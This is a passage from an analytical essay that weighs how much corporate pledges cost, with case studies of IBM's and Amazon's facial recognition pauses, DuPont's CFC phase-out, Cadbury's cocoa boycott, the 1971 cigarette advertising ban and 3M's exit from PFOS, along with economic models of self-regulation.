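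IBM later returned to part of that market. In June 2023 the British government awarded it a contract for a system that matches fingerprints and faces, with facial matching for law enforcement as the final stage. The contract is worth £54.7 million over eight years, including extensions, or about £7 million a year (Home Office, 2023). That is tiny for a company that spent $34 billion on the software firm Red Hat in 2019.

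IBM denied breaking its promise. Its spokesman told Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, that the system was not general purpose, was not used for mass surveillance and could not take in video. But the system compares a photo with a whole database, which IBM itself described in September 2020 as the kind of matching most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Campaigners from Black Lives Matter UK and Amnesty International said the contract was incompatible with the pledge. The words "general purpose" could be read either way. IBM's post announcing the pledge seems to have disappeared from its website in early 2022, according to TechSpot, which could not say why.

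Amazon's promise was narrower than IBM's, since it covered only police use and only for a year. But in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). A spokeswoman told Wilding in 2023 that the pause still applied to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations.

Amazon's revenue from police departments does not seem to be public, so an outsider cannot say whether its pause cost more than IBM's exit. Amazon's police sales may have been as small as IBM's whole facial recognition business. But Amazon kept its promise for at least three years, and if police demand for face matching was growing, each year of the pause cost it more than the last.

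## Were substitutes ready? DuPont and CFCs

Giving up a growing product can also cost a company little if it can sell the same customers something else. People have argued for decades over whether this was true of DuPont, the American chemical company that was once the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it sold under the name Freon. Customers used CFCs to cool refrigerators and cars, make plastic foam, clean electronic circuits and propel aerosol sprays. In March 1988, after years of resisting regulation, DuPont said it would stop making them.

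DuPont's executives said they had followed the science and had not thought about the money. A common reply is that DuPont already had replacements and wanted a ban so it could sell them. Outsiders cannot see the executives' motives, but they can estimate how much DuPont earned from CFCs and how close the replacements were to being ready.

### The promise and the aerosol collapse

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, a single atom of which can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any damage, and DuPont disputed the theory. In newspaper advertisements, its chairman said the company was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. DuPont repeated the promise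 to Congress.

The promise cost DuPont nothing, because it would bind only if the evidence appeared, and DuPont had not said how much evidence would be enough. The promise also helped the company argue for delay. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while scientists settled the question. DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory.

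DuPont's customers began dropping CFCs before the United States banned non-essential aerosols containing them in 1978. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would take CFCs out of its aerosols, and other companies followed. As much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk. After the ban, American consumption of CFCs fell by half, and DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business.

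DuPont had fought all of this, so it was not restraint, but it lowered the cost of leaving the CFC business later. American factories now had too much capacity, so DuPont could not raise its prices, while European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols.

DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year on substitutes in the 1970s. By the end of the decade its scientists had identified several, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. Then the pressure eased, as the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to 2–4% and the new Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. In the early 1980s DuPont spent nothing on developing substitutes. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. So the company expected to earn nothing from them as long as customers could buy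 CFCs.

### The turn, 1986 to 1988

Fred Meyer's gun sales and CVS's cigarette sales were shrinking before the companies gave them up, but CFC sales were not. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the American aerosol market. DuPont expected demand to keep growing by several percent a year.

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated how rising CFC output would affect ozone and found significant losses in almost every scenario. Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying group also believed that Congress or the EPA would impose strict rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed worldwide limits.

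DuPont was not yet offering to stop making CFCs. Its scientists had recommended holding production at the existing level, and the company wanted 20 to 30 years to switch to other chemicals, while the EPA wanted the switch made in ten. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required rich countries to halve production by the end of the century.

On 22 February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to honour its promise of the 1970s. Heckert refused on 4 March. He repeated the promise but said that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. In mid-March a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned by 2.3% between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were probably responsible. On 24 March Heckert told the senators that DuPont would move to a total phase-out,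 but he gave no date. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported the next day that company officials hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years.

Dwight Bedsole of DuPont later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. The timing gives him some support, because DuPont's commercial reasons for wanting a phase-out were as good in February as in late March, and only the evidence had changed. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had settled the financial question in 1986, when it decided its future lay with substitutes, so there was little left to discuss. Executives also knew the panel's findings would bring tougher rules. The vice-president for external affairs argued that rivals would announce their own withdrawals if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit.

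McFarland, a DuPont scientist, was the only member of the scientific panel who worked in industry. He was helping to assess the new evidence when Heckert wrote his refusal, although he may not have been free to tell DuPont what the panel had found.

### The profit at stake

DuPont's CFC sales were about $600 million a year, or 2% of its revenue. After-tax operating income (earnings after tax but before financing costs) was 1.6% of CFC sales from 1974 to 1979 and 3% in the early 1980s. At 3%, $600 million in sales produces $18 million in profit a year. Even after allowing for inflation, that is less than a quarter of the yearly profit CVS gave up when it stopped selling tobacco.

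The 3% margin dates from several years before the decision, and DuPont had been cutting its production costs since, so the margin may have been higher by 1988. But even double that margin would give a profit of only $36 million. DuPont said in 1992 that ending CFC production "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results".

A loss this small would not have stood out in DuPont's share price. The table shows the loss's present value at a discount rate of 8%, compared with DuPont's 1988 market value of about $20 billion.

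| What CFCs would have earned without the phase-out | Value of the lost profit | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| $18 million a year, growing by 3% a year | $370 million | 1.9% |
| $18 million a year, level | $225 million | 1.1% |
| Half of that, the part the treaty would still have allowed | $110 million | 0.6% |

All three losses are below the 2.9% threshold for a one-day event study. They also exclude what investors expected DuPont to earn from substitutes, and they are calculated as if the announcement was a surprise. It did not surprise DuPont's British rival ICI, whose spokesman said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would disappear. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, also doubts that financial markets would have reacted to CFC regulation. She adds that any share price movement would have been hard to attribute because DuPont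 was facing bad publicity over medical implants, for which it supplied raw material.

The pledge cost DuPont even less because it had no date. An immediate stop would have idled the company's CFC plants, which made up about 2% of its assets. It would also have angered customers who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs, and to whom DuPont hoped to sell the replacements. The company was still making CFCs for sale in 1995, at the request of the US government, though 75% less than in 1986. By then the law was closing the business anyway. President George H. W. Bush had announced that American production would end by the close of 1995, after DuPont had encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. DuPont made less than its legal allowance for four years, but demand was falling too, so the shortfall is poor evidence of sacrifice.

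### Why a ban could pay

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont backed international limits because it expected to earn more under them. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types, had become commodities, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. The substitutes would be harder to make, and the industry projected that they would sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few large companies had the skill and money to develop them, and each planned to specialise in certain compounds, so competition would be weaker and margins higher.

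Nobody would pay five times as much for substitutes while cheap CFCs were on sale, so only governments could create a market for them. A limit on CFC output was enough to start the change, because customers would not keep relying on a product they might soon be unable to buy. Most could also afford to switch. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs, a tenfold rise in the coolant's price adds $9, or less than 2% of the refrigerator's price.

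DuPont needed the rules to be international. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost a fifth of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, and a second American-only rule might have had the same effect. DuPont therefore supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. The companies that lost most were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the new chemicals, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs.

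DuPont's spending does not suggest that it had made the technical breakthrough European producers suspected at the time. Its budget for substitutes in the mid-1980s was about $5 million, less than half its normal rate of research spending for a business of that size. The budget rose to the normal rate only in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. A company sure of a lucrative replacement would probably have increased its spending sooner.

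DuPont then invested in alternatives, spending more than $500 million by 1993, about 28 times its yearly profit on CFCs. That makes sense only if it expected the new chemicals to earn far more than the old ones had. In signalling terms, the investment was a reducible cost, which DuPont would recover only if the world gave up CFCs. It is good evidence that the company wanted the phase-out, but no evidence of sacrifice.

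Maxwell and Briscoe had help from DuPont officials, but they give no internal forecast of the profits on substitutes, and they infer their explanation of the 1986 decision from the state of the market. The best contemporary evidence for that explanation may be a 1988 remark by the head of the Freon division, quoted by the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, that there was "an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there". The world made 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985, so if he meant the whole market, he expected it to shrink by more than half and still thought it attractive.

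### Known, workable and on sale

Whether DuPont "had" substitutes for CFCs depends on which stage of development counts. Chemists may know of a molecule with the right properties, engineers may be able to make it cheaply in bulk and have toxicity tests showing that it is safe, or customers may be able to buy it and use it in their equipment. A company can reach the first stage decades before the last.

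The search for CFC replacements could draw on known molecules. Chemists knew that good candidates would resemble CFCs but contain fewer chlorine atoms. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less harm to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Inventors were patenting compounds from these families as refrigerants in the 1930s. Dugoua calls the molecules "new-to-the-industry" because companies still had to learn how to make them cheaply, test their toxicity and redesign equipment around them.

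Readiness in March 1988 also varied between uses.

| Use | State of the substitutes in March 1988 |
|---|---|
| Aerosols | On sale in the United States since the 1970s, including pump sprays and roll-on deodorants |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22, already in large-scale production, and new blowing agents from DuPont |
| Cleaning electronic circuits | New solvents from DuPont |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Molecules known, but toxicity tests unfinished and most plants unbuilt |

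The last row mattered most to DuPont, which expected refrigeration and air conditioning to drive the growth of the business. The leading candidate was HFC-134a, which DuPont identified as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. So DuPont had a molecule and at least one process eight years before it promised to phase out CFCs, but it did not have a product. In 1988, Steed asked for five years to test for toxicity and build new plants. His estimate was about right, as DuPont said in its annual report for 1993 that it was making alternatives at eight plants, including the world's largest HFC-134a plant, in Corpus Christi, Texas.

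DuPont's public statements about whether substitutes were ready changed with its interests. While it opposed regulation, it said there were no effective substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration and electronics. While it supported the Montreal Protocol, it said it had substitutes or could soon develop them. In the 1990s it defended continued production by saying that economical substitutes did not yet exist for every use. All three statements could be true, because DuPont controlled much of the research. Its earlier decision to spend nothing on substitutes is one reason they were not ready.

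### A test for hidden inventions

Several writers have gone further, saying that substitutes were readily available before the negotiations. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun to move to safe alternatives. Others have suggested that companies developed the key technology in the late 1970s and kept it secret until a treaty made it valuable. If so, DuPont's expected cost was close to zero.

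Dugoua tested these claims by searching American patents and about 1.8 million scientific articles for every mention of 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had named as the best candidates to replace CFCs. The number of mentions was flat until 1987, then climbed year by year. The final version of the paper, Dugoua (2025), appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* with the same conclusion.

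She then checked whether chemical research in general was growing by comparing the candidates with 28 hazardous air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. The difference-in-differences estimate was about 21 extra patents a year for each molecule from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4.

The figure overstates the growth in inventions, because the method counts a patent once for each of the molecules it mentions, and 40% of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua also treated the 14 molecules as one group and compared it with a weighted blend of other chemicals, the synthetic-control approach that Andersen and Bauhoff used on CVS's share price. By that method, patents rose by about 135%, or 84 a year. This smaller estimate is probably the better guide, and it is still large.

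Secret research would not appear in patent records until companies filed applications. Dugoua reasoned that if companies had been hiding inventions, applications would have jumped within months of the treaty's signing, because several companies were working on the same molecules and each would have hurried to file before its rivals. She plotted monthly applications through 1988 and 1989 and found only a gradual rise. The pattern was broadly similar for companies that had patented substitutes before 1987 and for those that had not.

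DuPont and its American rival Allied were the most active companies, and most of their patents date from 1989 or later. But in the weeks after the signing, both filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily, which suggests to Dugoua that they had a head start on some technologies. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after the signing. Companies later filed hundreds, but a few early patents on the most valuable chemical could matter more than many later ones on lubricants or foams.

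The test also depends on companies wanting to patent what they knew. A company can keep some knowledge of how to run a chemical process secret, and patent counts would miss it. Dugoua replies that the hardest remaining work was proving that a substitute suited a particular use, which a supplier could not do without its customers. That is persuasive for refrigeration, where compressor makers had to redesign their machines, but less so for the early steps of making HFC-134a.

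Dugoua also asked whether public alarm over the ozone hole, rather than the treaty, had driven the research. She identified six of the molecules as having only industrial uses, which consumers never see, and patents on almost all of them also rose sharply.

This evidence counts against the idea that DuPont was hiding a finished substitute, but the company may have had a head start. It knew which molecules to pursue and had reason to think it could bring them to market sooner than most competitors. In judging cost, that confidence matters more than the state of its laboratories. Dugoua similarly thinks that governments signed the treaty because they expected the costs to be low, not because the costs were already low. DuPont's confidence made its expected cost small too, but that cost was uncertain, and the company still had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to keep it small.

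### The patent-expiry story

DuPont's patents on CFCs expired in the 1940s, four decades before the company changed its position. This contradicts a popular version of the case, in which the patents were about to run out in the 1980s and DuPont backed a ban so it could replace CFCs with newly patented chemicals. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence on the decision. Their denial would be weak evidence by itself, since they had an interest in making it, but the dates support it.

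The story does contain a sound idea, which is that a company whose patents on substitutes are running out has some reason to prefer an early ban to a late one. CFCs were no longer protected by patents, so any competent chemical company could make them, which is partly why DuPont earned so little on them. New processes for making substitutes could be patented. An American patent lasted 17 years from the date it was granted, so DuPont's 1980 patent on making HFC-134a would expire in 1997 whether or not anyone was buying the chemical. There is no direct evidence that DuPont's managers thought about it this way.

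### What DuPont failed to capture

DuPont gained less from the substitutes than Maxwell and Briscoe's account of the plan suggests, because much of the demand for CFCs shifted to alternatives the company did not sell.

Electronics companies were DuPont's worst disappointment. They had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and DuPont planned to sell them a replacement. Instead, they moved quickly to water-based cleaning or to ways of making boards that needed no cleaning. The environmental manager of one large company said that "the writing was on the wall" and that the company preferred to move at its own pace. A group that included AT&T, IBM and Northern Telecom shared what its members learned with anyone, free of charge.

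A substitute can be ready without helping the company that gives up the product. A water-based cleaner made the phase-out cheap for the customer, but DuPont permanently lost a sale it had hoped to keep. When a company or its critic argues that abandoning a product cost the company nothing because substitutes existed, it matters who was selling them.

The shrinking supply of CFCs allowed producers to charge more for what was left. But DuPont held its prices down to keep customers for the substitutes, and from 1990 Congress taxed CFCs, which captured some of the extra revenue DuPont might otherwise have received. In the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, Congress also limited HCFCs, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. HFC-134a does not damage ozone, but its future was also uncertain because it is a powerful greenhouse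 gas.

C2ES (2015), an American climate-policy think tank, estimates that recycling, lower emissions and entirely different technologies replaced up to 85% of ozone-depleting substances, which would leave as little as 15% for new chemicals. To replace the $18 million from CFCs and pay an 8% return on the $500 million investment, the substitutes had to earn $58 million a year. The table shows the margin this required at the projected prices, using both the 15% figure and DuPont's hoped-for 40%, and assuming that DuPont kept its share of the market.

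| Share of old CFC volume that new chemicals replace | Price compared with CFCs | DuPont's yearly sales | After-tax margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 times | $2,400 million | 2.4% |
| 40% | 5 times | $1,200 million | 4.8% |
| 15% | 10 times | $900 million | 6.4% |
| 15% | 5 times | $450 million | 12.9% |

If things went as DuPont hoped, the substitutes needed to earn hardly more than the 3% that CFCs had earned. If most customers left and prices were at the low end, the substitutes had to earn four times as much, which a specialty chemical could probably do. The 85% is a maximum and covers other substances besides CFCs, so DuPont's actual position probably lies between the rows.

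This calculation overstates DuPont's sacrifice because it assumes that CFC sales would otherwise have been unlimited. If Steed was right that strict American rules were coming anyway, then without the treaty DuPont would have lost much of its CFC business while European rivals kept theirs. Compared with that outcome, supporting the treaty probably saved the company money even if the substitutes did badly. A company with no interest in the ozone layer would have had good reason to do the same from 1986 onwards, so the support is weak evidence that DuPont cared. DuPont would have given stronger evidence if it had stopped making CFCs, or set a date for stopping, before it had any prospect of a market for replacements. The senators asked for roughly that in February 1988, and Heckert refused.

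### Cadbury and the Gold Coast

The British chocolate maker Cadbury raises the same question about timing, though it needed another supply of cocoa rather than another product. In 1901 Cadbury heard reports of slave labour on the cocoa plantations of São Tomé, a Portuguese island colony off West Africa that then supplied around half of the company's cocoa. Cadbury's owners were Quakers, members of a church with a long record of opposing slavery, yet the company kept buying until March 1909, when it announced a boycott with its British rivals Fry and Rowntree.

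In the meantime, William Cadbury, one of the company's directors, went to Lisbon to press for reform, and the company helped send an investigator, Joseph Burtt, to São Tomé and to Angola, where the labourers came from. The directors argued that they would have more influence if they remained customers, and the British Foreign Office encouraged them to be patient.

Over the same years, African farmers in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, were building a new cocoa industry. The colony exported about 1,000 tons in 1901, when São Tomé was exporting more than ten times as much. Its exports reached about 20,000 tons in 1909 and 40,000 tons in 1911, making it the world's largest producer. Cadbury set up its own buying operation there around 1907.

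A boycott in 1901 would therefore have been expensive, since Cadbury would have had to outbid other buyers for half of its cocoa. By 1909 it had been buying in the Gold Coast for about two years and could expect supplies to keep growing. We would expect this order of events if the company had waited for a replacement. But Burtt's findings reached the company at about the time it started buying in the Gold Coast, so the dates fit equally well if it had waited for proof. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need internal records from before 1907, especially any in which the directors discussed Gold Coast beans while deciding to postpone a boycott.

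Cadbury also had a legal reason to act in 1909. The previous September, the *Standard*, a London newspaper, had accused it of hypocrisy over São Tomé, and Cadbury had sued for libel. It announced the boycott before the trial. The jury found for the company that December but awarded it one farthing, a quarter of a penny, in damages.

Acting with Fry and Rowntree reduced the cost further, because neither rival could then undercut Cadbury with São Tomé cocoa. But Cadbury could not expect the reward that DuPont hoped for. Cocoa was an ingredient, and customers would not pay five times the price for a bar made with beans from a different colony. Apart from any gain in reputation, Cadbury could at best hope to pay no more for Gold Coast cocoa than it had paid for cocoa before.

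## What a pledge can earn back

Cadbury could expect little from its boycott beyond goodwill. Other companies have gained much more from their restraint, such as avoiding a new law from Congress or a lawsuit. Analysts often leave these gains out because they don't appear in company accounts.

### Keeping a law away

People who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, which takes time and money. Companies can exploit this by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to campaign for more, knowing that the firms will lobby against them. Finally, the firms make and sell their product under whatever rules result.

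Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 units, and each unit cut is worth $1 million to consumers and costs the industry $1 million. Campaigning for the law would cost consumers $4 million, and fighting the campaign would cost the industry $2 million. If the industry cuts 6 units first, a campaign could win only 4 more. Those are worth exactly what the campaign costs, so consumers have no reason to start one.

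| What happens | Total cut (units) | Consumers' net gain ($ million) | Industry's cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary cut, then a law | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Voluntary cut of 7, then a law | 11 | 7 | 13 |
| Voluntary cut of 7, no campaign | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The industry can say it spent $7 million on cleaner production that no law required. But it came out $5 million ahead, because avoiding a law saved it $12 million. Consumers are also slightly better off than they would be under the law, even though pollution falls by less. Maxwell and colleagues show that this holds generally in their model, provided that lobbying by one side doesn't much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. But people who suffer from the pollution and don't buy the product have no say in the model.

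The size of the voluntary cut depends on how much it costs consumers to campaign. If a campaign cost them $9 million, a cut of just over one unit would be enough to prevent it, and above $10 million the industry wouldn't need to cut anything. The model therefore predicts bigger pledges where opponents are better organised. In the working-paper version, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) tested this on the 17 chemicals of the 33/50 programme, using releases in each US state from 1987 to 1992. States with more members per head in two environmental groups had lower releases per dollar of industrial output.

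This fits the theory, but environmentalists are also customers, neighbours and employees, so companies may have responded to them for other reasons. The paper also treats the cuts as voluntary because the chemicals were unregulated, though one of them, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, was already due to be banned.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides more direct evidence from experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. Full participation is difficult to achieve because each company would rather let its rivals pay to prevent regulation. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour allowing companies to coordinate voluntary cuts, which antitrust law normally forbids.

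The strategy can also backfire. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, point out that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more of the companies that have shown they can be greener.

### Being ready for a law

A company can also gain when a law it has prepared for becomes more likely. On the evening of Friday 26 June 2009, the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212, which few people had expected. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit.

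Some companies already belonged to a voluntary market of this kind, the Chicago Climate Exchange. Its members made legally binding promises to cut their emissions by a total of 6% by 2010, and had outsiders verify the results. The Climate Leaders programme had no permit trading and did not require independent checks.

Over the next two trading days, shares in 31 members of the exchange gained an average of 0.9% more than the overall market's movement would predict. After also adjusting for how each company's industry moved, the gain was 0.8%. Shares in 41 members of Climate Leaders gained 0.4% on the first measure, which was not statistically significant. Investors seem to have thought the exchange's members would find the new law cheaper to obey.

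The evidence for this is suggestive at best. With the industry adjustment, the 0.8% gain is significant only at the 10% level, and the first-day gain alone isn't significant. Shares rose at 24 of the 31 exchange members, but also at 26 of the 41 Climate Leaders. And companies that could cut emissions cheaply may have been the most likely to join the exchange, in which case investors were rewarding their low costs rather than their membership.

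Investors had not measurably reacted when companies joined the exchange, whereas Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found a 1% loss for Climate Leaders. One explanation is that the expected benefit under a future law roughly covered the cost of joining. But the exchange result is based on only 20 announcements, too few to rule out a 1% loss.

The benefit depended on the passage of a bill that the Senate abandoned in July 2010. That November the exchange announced that it would close its programme because companies had lost interest in trading without a law.

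### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company can profit from a change that raises its own production costs, as long as the change hurts competitors more. Competitors raise their prices or sell less, which pushes up the market price. The company gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does and it doesn't lose too many sales.

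Suppose a company sells 10 million units at $10 each and spends $8 to make each one, for a profit of $20 million. A new safety rule adds $1 to its unit cost and $3 to the unit costs of its smaller rivals, and the market price rises to $12. Even if the company's sales fall to 9 million units, its profit rises to 9 million × ($12 − $9), or $27 million. Rules often have this uneven effect because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A $5 million testing laboratory adds 50 cents a unit for a company that makes 10 million units a year and $5 a unit for one that makes a million.

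A pledge has this effect only if rivals have to match it because of a law, an industry code or the demands of large customers. When a company restrains itself and then asks the government to bind everyone, as DuPont did over CFCs and some AI companies do now, outsiders have to work out whether it wants to avoid being undercut or to gain an advantage over rivals. A rule that costs every producer the same per unit protects the company from being undercut but gives it no advantage. Estimates of what compliance would cost small competitors are therefore better evidence of its motive than the company's own explanation.

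### Ending a costly contest

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that America's nine cigarette makers were willing to stop advertising on television and radio. They would stop by September 1970, when their contracts ended, or at the end of 1969 if broadcasters released them. Time's *Tobacco* called the offer close to an unconditional surrender. The political scientist Gideon Doron argues in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* that the industry got what it wanted.

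If cigarette commercials mostly move smokers from one brand to another, the whole industry saves money when every company stops running them, but a company that stops alone loses customers. A Philip Morris executive said in 1971 that the main purpose of its television advertising was to get smokers to switch brands. This was a convenient claim when critics were accusing the industry of recruiting the young, but it has independent support. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) finds that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes but did stimulate competition before the ban.

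Cigarette commercials had also begun to give opponents free airtime, because the broadcasting regulator, the FCC, had ruled in 1967 that stations carrying them must also air the other side. From 1968 to 1970 stations broadcast anti-smoking messages worth about $50 million a year in airtime, and according to Doron, smoking per person fell by 2.6% a year. If the commercials stopped, stations no longer had to carry these messages.

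In 1968 the stockbroker Smith, Barney had estimated that a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising that year would raise earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies, Lorillard and Liggett and Myers. The industry's one condition for withdrawing was that Congress exempt it from antitrust law, since a joint withdrawal might count as collusion. The industry turned down the broadcasters' plan for a gradual four-year withdrawal. Congress passed a ban in April 1970, and it took effect on 2 January 1971.

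The industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and total cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year over the next five years. Doron takes the rise as a sign that ending the anti-smoking messages helped the companies. His comparison exaggerates the turnaround because it sets an earlier per-person decline against a later rise in total sales, which also grow with the population. Tremblay and Tremblay argue in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that the ban weakened competition, which raised prices and so reduced smoking. That would still have suited the companies, since they could earn more on each pack.

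Researchers also disagree about how long the savings lasted. Doron reports that advertising spending stayed well below its 1964–71 average for five years after 1971, while *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* finds that it had passed its old level within five years of the ban.

The ban may have protected the established companies for longer. Newcomers could hardly launch a national brand without television, and *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) finds that smokers stuck to their usual brands more after the ban. Mother Jones reports that Cullman had foreseen the barrier to new competitors, and that the industry's lawyers got the law to include a clause that became a key defence against smokers' lawsuits.

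The evidence from share prices is less certain. Mitchell and Mulherin's event study of the ban, *Finessing the Political System* (1988), reported that the cigarette companies' shares had gained. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, re-examined the ban and got results that conflicted with earlier work. The disagreement is unsurprising, since the ban followed more than a year of proposals, hearings and votes, and investors didn't learn of it on any single day. Wooster and Gallet (2005) looked at 23 dates between 1964 and 1971 and estimated that anti-smoking policies together cost the industry about $1.5 billion. The ban could still have helped the companies, as the least bad outcome of a period that was going against them.

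In any case, the companies were about to lose the commercials they offered to give up, because the FCC had proposed a ban earlier in 1969. The offer would have ended the advertising at most a few months sooner, and the companies had good reason to want it to end.

### Avoiding liability

On 16 May 2000 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, which it used in products such as Scotchgard stain repellent. PFOS builds up in the body and hardly breaks down in the environment. 3M's own tests had found it in the blood of people with no connection to the company's factories.

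3M said the products brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in yearly sales, or roughly $320 million, and expected a one-time charge of about $200 million. It gave up a larger share of its revenue than CVS did with tobacco, and CVS had no comparable exit cost.

3M presented the decision as voluntary, but the EPA had been pressing it to act. Agency officials told *The New York Times* that week that they would have moved to take the chemical off the market if the company hadn't. If 3M had kept selling it, the company would probably have had a few more years of sales under investigation before being forced to stop. Counting the $320 million as a permanent yearly loss would therefore greatly overstate the cost.

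Stopping also limited the harm for which people could later sue, though not the harm from PFOS that 3M had already sold. In 2023 the company agreed to pay American public water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over contamination with PFAS, the wider family of chemicals to which PFOS belongs. That is more than 30 times the annual sales it gave up in 2000. Each further year of production would presumably have added to the bill, but nobody can say by how much, or how large 3M's managers in 2000 thought the bill might be. Avoided liability may have been the largest gain from the exit, but it is also the gain for which outsiders have the least evidence.

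### Reputation with customers, staff and investors

Companies often justify a pledge by its effect on their reputation. That effect is hard to measure because good companies differ from bad ones in many other ways. *Does It Pay to Be Good?* (Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 2009) combined 251 estimates of the link between companies' social and financial performance and found an average correlation of 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in financial performance. Some of that correlation probably exists because profitable companies can better afford good works.

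Field experiments avoid that problem. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) put either a Fair Trade label, which promises farmers better terms, or a meaningless label on coffee in 26 American grocery stores. The Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10%. When the labelled coffee cost 8 or 9% more, sales of the more expensive of the two varieties held steady, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30%. Many customers seem to prefer Fair Trade coffee only if it costs no more.

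Job applicants may respond more strongly. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a firm and advertised real jobs. Describing the work as socially useful brought in 25% more applicants, about the same increase as a 36% rise in pay would have. But the jobs were short and the firm was new, so applicants knew almost nothing else about it. They would probably learn much less from one more pledge by a well-known company.

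Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, studied what happened when the research firm Morningstar began rating American mutual funds for sustainability in 2016. Investors put more than $24 billion into the top-rated funds and took more than $12 billion out of the lowest-rated ones. They were choosing between funds, which is only indirectly related to any one company's cost of raising money.

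None of these experiments tests what happens when a company gives up a profitable product, and the evidence from companies that did is thin and mixed. CVS never said how many contracts its tobacco decision had won, and Dick's lost customers and staff who disagreed with its policy. An analyst estimating the reputational gain should probably start close to zero and ask the company for evidence of anything larger.

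### Is a pledge that pays worth less?

A cheap pledge is no evidence of motive, because an indifferent company might have made the same one. The industry in the pollution example cuts 7 units without caring about pollution, and an outsider could not tell it from an industry that cared.

The cigarette makers' offer is weak evidence too, because a year before making the offer they could read a broker's forecast of higher earnings. Companies that joined the Chicago Climate Exchange were taking a chance on a law that might never pass, so an indifferent company would have had less reason to join.

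A profitable pledge may still be the better guide to what the company will do next. When profits fall or a new chief executive arrives, managers have a reason to drop a promise that loses money every year, but not one that makes money. This holds only while the promise stays profitable. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary pollution cuts have to be binding, for example because firms build them into their factories or sell an environmental group the right to dictate how they produce. Otherwise the industry could reverse the cuts once the campaign against it ended.

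The cigarette makers saved on broadcast advertising every year, but without the law, any one of them could have won customers by returning to television while the others stayed away. A profitable pledge by a whole industry can break down as easily as an expensive one unless a law enforces it or each company loses the gain as soon as it breaks its word.

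## Promises whose cost falls due later

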